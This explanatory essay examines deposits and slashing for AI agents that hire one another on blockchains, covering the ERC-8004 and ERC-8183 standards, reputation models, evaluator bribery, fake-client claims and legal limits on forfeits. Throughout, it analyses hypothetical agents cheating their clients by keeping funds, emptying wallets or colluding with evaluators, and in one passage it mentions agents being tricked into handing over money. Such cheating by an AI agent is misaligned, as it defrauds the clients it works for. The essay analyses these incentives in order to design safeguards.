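A refundable fee would discourage many worthless claims. If each appeal to the outside judge cost $400, returned only to claimants who won, someone filing a false claim would lose about $46 on average. A researcher with a real flaw and a 90 percent chance of convincing the judge would lose an average of only $40 in fees, against an expected prize of $36,000.

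## Deposits posted by AI agents

AI agents are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little supervision. They can now hire and pay one another without revealing who runs them, so someone cheated by an agent may not know whom to sue. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, notes that nobody can take an agent to court or meaningfully fine it. Developers have therefore proposed that agents put down deposits, called stakes, which a program takes away if they cheat. This penalty is called slashing.

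### How agents trade

Most of these systems run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that no single one can rewrite it. An agent's account on the ledger is called a wallet, and whoever has its secret key can spend the money in it. Anyone can create a wallet without showing identification. A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain that can hold money and pay it out under the rules in its code, so it can act as an escrow agent.

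Payments between agents came first. x402, a system launched in May 2025, lets a program pay for data or computing as it requests them, usually in stablecoins, which are tokens that aim to stay worth a dollar. Two draft standards for the Ethereum blockchain followed. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed three public registries that help agents decide whom to trust:

- The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token, which its owner can sell.
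- The reputation registry collects clients' ratings.
- The validation registry records checks of an agent's work, scored from 0 to 100.

Anyone can register an agent for a transaction fee, according to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Explorer*. The later text of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* acknowledges that an operator could use fake clients to inflate an agent's ratings. It also lets the agent's owner pick the validator, as the plants in Gujarat picked their auditors. Any penalty is left to the validator's system.

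*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), the second standard, is a draft that covers the job itself. A client pays into escrow, a provider does the work, and an evaluator decides whether the provider gets the money. Suppose a company's purchasing agent wants to exchange $100 of one stablecoin for another and hires a second agent to do it for a small fee.

| Step | Who controls it |
|---|---|
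| Create the job, set a deadline and name the evaluator | Client |
| Propose the fee | Client or provider |
| Pay the fee into escrow | Client |
| Deliver the work | Provider |
| Approve it, which pays the provider, or reject it, which refunds the client | Evaluator alone |
| Trigger a refund after the deadline | Anyone |

The client can name itself as evaluator. It could then accept good work, reject it and take its money back, or let the deadline pass. The standard has no appeal process. Some versions add one, and EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents* reports that BNB Chain's version uses an outside system to settle disputes.

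An outside evaluator may instead favor approving the work. In the sample code that Crapis and colleagues published, an evaluator can earn a percentage of the fee only if it approves.

The provider posts no deposit under the basic standard, so the worst penalty for a bad provider is not getting paid. That may be enough when the client risks only the fee, but in the currency exchange the provider also needs the client's $100. Crapis and colleagues sketch an add-on that forwards this money to the provider at the start and collects the new currency on delivery. If the provider never delivers, the client gets back only its fee. If the evaluator rejects the delivery, the add-on returns the new currency to the provider, which already has the client's $100. The provider can therefore gain about $100 by cheating on this job.

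### Three places to keep $120

Suppose the provider promises to forfeit $120 if it cheats. Whether this protects the client depends on where the $120 is held, even if the provider has no reputation to lose (*R* is zero).

If the deposit is just the balance of the provider's own wallet, the client can see it on the public ledger. But the provider can keep the client's $100 and then empty the wallet, paying only a transaction fee.

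A smart contract can hold the deposit instead, but many contracts have an owner who can change them. The administrator of Crapis and colleagues' sample contract can replace its code and, while a job is under way, raise the platform's share to as much as the provider's whole payment. If the provider's operator controls the contract, the deposit is no safer than in the wallet. If someone else does, the provider could offer that person $30 to release the deposit and still come out $70 ahead. Schelling's house seller similarly offered the third party money to cancel the buyer's bet.

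Some developers add a timelock, which delays any change to a contract so that users can see it before it takes effect. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8183*, a developer from the CardZero project describes a 48-hour delay. This protects a client only if the job and any dispute finish before the change takes effect. A 12-hour job followed by a 24-hour complaint period would be safe, but the same job with a 48-hour complaint period would not.

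In the third arrangement, nobody can alter the contract. It holds the deposit until a challenge period has passed and pays out according to the ruling of an evaluator neither side controls.

| Where the $120 is | Cheapest way out | Escape cost (*k*) | Cost of cheating if caught | Against a gain of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet the provider controls | Empty it | About 0 | About 0 | Fails |
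| Contract whose owner can alter it | Pay the owner | $30 | $30 | Fails |
| Locked contract, independent evaluator | None cheaper than paying | At least $120 | $120 | Holds if detection is likely enough |

In the last row, the deposit deters cheating only if the provider expects to be caught more than about 83 percent of the time (100/120). At 80 percent, cheating costs $96 on average, which is less than the $100 it gains.

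For some work, detecting a wrong result can be nearly automatic. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, the developers of AgentChain describe a system for computing jobs in which anyone can dispute a result within 24 hours, or up to 48 if the network is busy. The two sides then narrow their disagreement to a single step of the calculation, which the contract checks. For a calculation of four billion steps, the narrowing takes 11 rounds. The system only works if a contract can check the work step by step, so it can't settle whether a translation reads well.

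When an evaluator decides whether a provider loses its deposit, the provider may find it cheaper to bribe the evaluator than to forfeit the money. A provider with a $100 deposit could pay almost $100 for a favorable ruling and still gain. A developer in the discussion of *ERC-8183* suggests that evaluators put down stakes too, and that the contract pick them at random so that clients can't choose their own. An evaluator would have to risk more than $100 to resist the provider's largest bribe, which is a lot to ask for a small fee. One team switched to a fixed fee because a 0.5 percent fee on a $1 job is only half a cent.

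A contract can also require the client, provider and evaluator to use different wallets, but one person may hold the keys to all three. As another participant in the discussion of *ERC-8183* put it, the standard can enforce separate roles, but something else has to establish that the parties act independently.

### Twelve requests

Requests for a ruling seem to be rare. Moonbeam's *The bond should pay the victim* (2026) cites the ERC-8183 discussion for a figure of twelve resolution requests among 96,475 registered agents, or about one for every 8,000. Moonbeam takes this as evidence that people skip verification when it is optional. It has a commercial interest in this conclusion, which it discloses, because it is developing contracts that would make verification a condition of payment and charge clients a premium for a guarantee. It says the contracts are not yet in use.

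The figure is secondhand and hard to interpret without the number of jobs. Registration is cheap, so many of those agents may never have worked. Twelve requests would be a lot for 200 jobs but almost none for two million. Clients may also have been satisfied, or decided a job worth a few cents was not worth disputing. If most bad work does go unchallenged, though, a $120 deposit will not deter anyone from stealing $100.

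### Reputation that an agent can abandon

An agent with a good record attracts more work, much as a country that repays its debts can borrow again. But an agent, unlike a country, can escape a bad record by returning under another name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models when the value of a reputation is enough to keep an agent honest.

In the model, reputation is a form of capital that consists of an agent's average rating and the depth of the record behind it. These determine how much money clients entrust to the agent in each period, *v*. An honest agent earns a fee *f* on each dollar and chooses how much to spend on quality, *c*, which improves its future rating. An agent that cheats keeps a share *θ* of the money, pays a restart cost *r* and begins again with little or no reputation. If it has staked *s* on each dollar, it loses that too. Locking up a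 dollar of stake costs the agent *a* per period, because it could have used the money elsewhere.

Let *V* be the value of everything an agent can expect to earn from a given reputation, and let *β* be the weight it gives the next period relative to this one. The agent stays honest if

*fv* − *asv* − *c* + *βV*(improved or maintained reputation) ≥ (*θ* − *s*)*v* − *r* + *βV*(reputation after restarting)

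The left side is this period's profit from honest work plus the value of the future it leads to. The right side is the one-time gain from cheating plus the value of starting over.

Suppose an established agent handles $100 a month and could steal all of it. It earns a 6 percent fee, has no deposit, and values a dollar next month at 95 cents. Ignoring the cost of quality, honest work is worth 6/(1 − 0.95) = $120. Cheating brings in $100, less the $5 it takes to restart under a new identity. If the new identity never found customers, cheating would be worth $95, and the agent would stay honest.

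If the agent could rebuild its business in two years, the rebuilt business would be worth 0.95²⁴ × $120, or about $35 today. Cheating would then be worth $130, so the agent would cheat. If rebuilding took three years, cheating would be worth about $114, and the agent would not cheat. Reputation deters cheating better when it is harder for newcomers to win trust, but this also makes it harder for honest newcomers to get started.

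A deposit can make up the difference. The next table assumes that rebuilding takes two years and that the new identity eventually has to post the same deposit.

| Deposit | Honest work, if locking money costs 1% a month | Cheating | Honest work, if locking money costs 5% a month | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $120 | $130 | $120 | $130 |
| $20 | $116 | $109 | $100 | $104 |
| $40 | $112 | $88 | $80 | $78 |
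| $120 | $96 | $3 | $0 | −$25 |

When locking up money is cheap, a $20 deposit is enough, because the agent's reputation provides most of its incentive to keep the commitment. When locking up money is expensive, the agent needs a deposit of about $40. A $120 deposit would cost the agent its whole fee, so an honest agent would leave the market.

Gatta and colleagues find the same trade-off in general. If reputation changes very slowly and honest work stays profitable, raising the stake never makes cheating more profitable than honesty for an agent that would otherwise be honest. This generally holds in their numerical solutions too, which let reputation change faster. But a larger stake leads an honest agent to put less effort into quality, because each extra dollar of business earns it less. They recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating, and suggest paying interest on it or accepting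 assets that have few other uses.

They also show that a better reputation can make cheating more tempting, because it gives an agent more money to steal as well as more business to lose. If the agent has no stake and its reputation changes slowly, the temptation outweighs the potential loss when *θ* is greater than *f*/(1 − *β*), the lifetime fees on a steady dollar of business. In the example, the agent can steal $1.00 of each dollar and earn $1.20 in lifetime fees, so reputation restrains it. With a 4 percent fee it would earn only 80 cents, and the agents with the best records would have the most to gain from cheating.

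Gatta and colleagues also found, in numerical solutions, that cheating was generally profitable in fewer situations when the agent had to start again under a new identity than when it could keep its old one with a lower rating. The old identity's long record still attracts customers. It is a problem if new identities are easy to get, but it may be a worse one if established identities can quickly recover their reputation.

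The paper has no data on real agents, and its model leaves out the sale of identities, which ERC-8004 allows. An operator who is about to quit could sell an agent's identity, along with its good reputation, for $50 to someone who then takes $100 from the next client. A deposit guards against this better than a reputation does, provided buyers have to post their own deposit.

### Burn the deposit or pay the victim?

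Developers who want providers to post deposits disagree about what to do with a forfeited one. Some designs burn it, which means destroying the tokens. AgentBond, a project described in the ERC-8004 discussion, pays the deposit to the client.

Moonbeam also proposes paying the client, up to the amount of damage that a ruling establishes. It argues that burning the deposit punishes the provider without compensating the victim, and that buyers would be more willing to hire strangers if they knew they would be repaid for bad work. The limit would stop clients from profiting when a job goes wrong. Compensation also gives victims a reason to complain. If a complaint costs $5 in fees and effort and the deposit will be burned, a cheated client gains nothing by complaining, so fewer cheats get caught.

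But compensation can be easier to abuse. Suppose an agent uses one deposit of $120 to back all its jobs. It steals $100 from a real client and deliberately botches a $120 job for a second client that its operator secretly controls. If the false client claims first, the operator gets the $120 back and nothing is left for the real client. An honest evaluator would not prevent this, because the second job really did fail. Under the basic ERC-8183 rules, the false client could even appoint itself evaluator. The false client would also recover its payment from escrow, so the trick would cost little more than transaction fees.

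Dividing the deposit among everyone who claims within a week would not help much. If there is one real claim for $100 and the operator files a false one for the same amount, it gets back $60 and still gains $40. With nine false claims, it gets back $108.

Burning avoids this problem because the operator loses the $120 no matter who complains. Another solution is a separate deposit for each job, so that a false client can win back only that job's deposit. Moonbeam's planned contracts seem to work this way, since they require a deposit larger than the job's price when the client funds the job. But an agent with five such jobs under way would have to lock up $600.

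AgentChain gives the winner of a dispute both sides' deposits and the client's payment. If any challenger can collect, a dishonest worker could have an accomplice challenge its result before the client does. The accomplice would recover the worker's deposit and take the client's payment.

Burning deposits does not stop every abuse either. A dishonest client who controls the evaluator could threaten to have a good provider's deposit destroyed unless the provider pays. A provider with $120 at stake might pay almost that much.

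Moonbeam's limit also weakens deterrence. If the client receives $100 and the remaining $20 goes back to the provider, a provider caught cheating loses only the $100 it gained. With a 90 percent chance of detection, the expected loss is $90, so cheating is still profitable. Paying $100 to the client and burning the other $20 would raise the expected loss to $108, preserving both compensation and deterrence, at least when each job has its own deposit.

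A similar question is whether to pay the affected client automatically when an evaluator loses its stake for a bad ruling. A participant in the discussion of *ERC-8183* opposed this because systems slash evaluators for different reasons, some unrelated to the client's loss. On that view, the slash would count only as evidence.

### How large a pledge can be

A deposit can't grow without limit to make up for weak detection. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, writes that a pledge by a provider of AI-assisted services must be large enough to compensate the client, but small enough for the provider to pay and for a court to enforce.

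The first condition depends on how often the client can prove a failure. If a failure costs the client $100 and it can prove four failures out of five, the pledge has to be at least 100/0.8 = $125 for the client to break even on average, so the $120 deposit falls slightly short. If the client could prove only half of the failures, the pledge would have to be at least $200.

The second condition rules out many large jobs. An owner with $5,000 cannot credibly guarantee work that could cause $50,000 of damage. A surety could back the agent, as sureties do for coal mines. But insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, which, according to Bauer, leave providers with only their own capital.

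The third condition varies by country. In *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), Britain's Supreme Court held that a contract term is an unenforceable penalty only if the burden it imposes is out of all proportion to any legitimate interest of the other party. That interest can go beyond compensation. In a companion case, the court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park because the operator had an interest in making the parking scheme work. An English court would therefore probably accept a $120 forfeit for a $100 loss. American courts tie the amount more closely to the loss, and in Bauer's model, pledges in the United States and Austria end up worth no more than compensation. A client there with a four-in-five chance of proving a $100 loss could expect to recover only $80 on average.

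Bauer adds that the three conditions can affect one another. If insurers withdraw and pledges shrink, courts see fewer pledges that protect anything beyond compensation and may become less willing to enforce large ones. In the model, this does not necessarily reverse when insurance returns. The result is theoretical and concerns human oversight of AI rather than agents' deposits, and Bauer knows of no court that has accepted the interest on which it depends. Bauer also runs a compliance consultancy and sells a book based on this line of research.

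A smart contract moves the deposit before any judge has seen the case, which shifts the burden of going to court to the provider's owner, who would have to sue to recover an excessive forfeit. Few owners would sue over $20. They might sue over a large job, but they would first have to find out who controls the wallet that received the money. If the contract burned the deposit, there would be no recipient to sue.

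In *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, Baxi (2026) proposes capping the total penalties on an agent's current contracts. Independent tests would measure how well the agent follows instructions and resists manipulation, and its weakest result would set the cap. The cap would shrink over time unless the agent passed new tests. An agent with a $120 cap could not take on five jobs with a $100 penalty each, so it could not promise far more than it had shown it could deliver. But the scheme covers only tasks whose results a program can check, and it depends on tests that Baxi designed.

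### Whose money is it?

The calculations so far assume that the party deciding whether to cheat also loses the deposit. This is often not true of AI agents, because the program chooses each action but a person or company usually owns the money. Some operators don't let the agent hold the keys. One participant in the ERC-8004 discussion described a payment system in which the agent's owner sets spending limits that the agent cannot bypass. Another said a regulated custodian often holds the key.

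A deposit affects an AI agent's choices only if the agent's instructions or training make it avoid losses. The deposit can still influence the owner, who can test the agent, supervise it or switch it off. Suppose an agent fails at 10 percent of its jobs and forfeits $120 each time. If the owner can cut the failure rate to 2 percent by spending $5 a job on checks, the expected forfeit falls from $12 to $2.40 per job. The checks are then worth buying, though the owner might not run them without the deposit.

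A deposit posted by an AI agent gives its owner a reason to be careful only if the owner's own money is at risk. If outside investors supply the deposit in return for a share of the fees, the owner can be careless at their expense, unless they can monitor the owner. An attacker who tricks an honest agent into handing over a client's $100 loses nothing when the contract slashes the agent's deposit. The deposit can then compensate the client and push the owner to improve security, but it does not deter the attacker.

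When a deposit is too small to cover the harm, someone else has to be liable for the rest. One contributor to the ERC-8004 discussion asked whether that should be the company that deployed the agent, the agent's operator or the evaluator, and noted that agents have no standard way to decide this. Under Baxi's proposal, an agent that delegates work is liable for its subcontractors' violations. This would discourage an operator from passing a risky job to a disposable agent with no assets, but the agent at the top of the chain still needs an owner who can pay.

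Existing law can often hold that owner liable, if the victim can identify it. California already bars a defendant from blaming harm on an AI that acted autonomously. The European Commission abandoned a separate directive on AI liability in February 2025, but EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to adopt a revised product liability directive, which makes it easier to prove that a complex product was defective. The revised directive mainly covers injuries and damage to personal property, so it would do little for a business whose money an agent had kept.

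Another proposal in the ERC-8004 discussion would require every agent's transaction to carry a signature from whoever authorized it. This is meant to let victims trace the agent to a responsible party, but the signature identifies only another wallet. If that wallet belongs to a known company with assets, a deposit mostly saves the client a lawsuit, but if nobody can connect the wallet to a person, the deposit may be all the client can recover.
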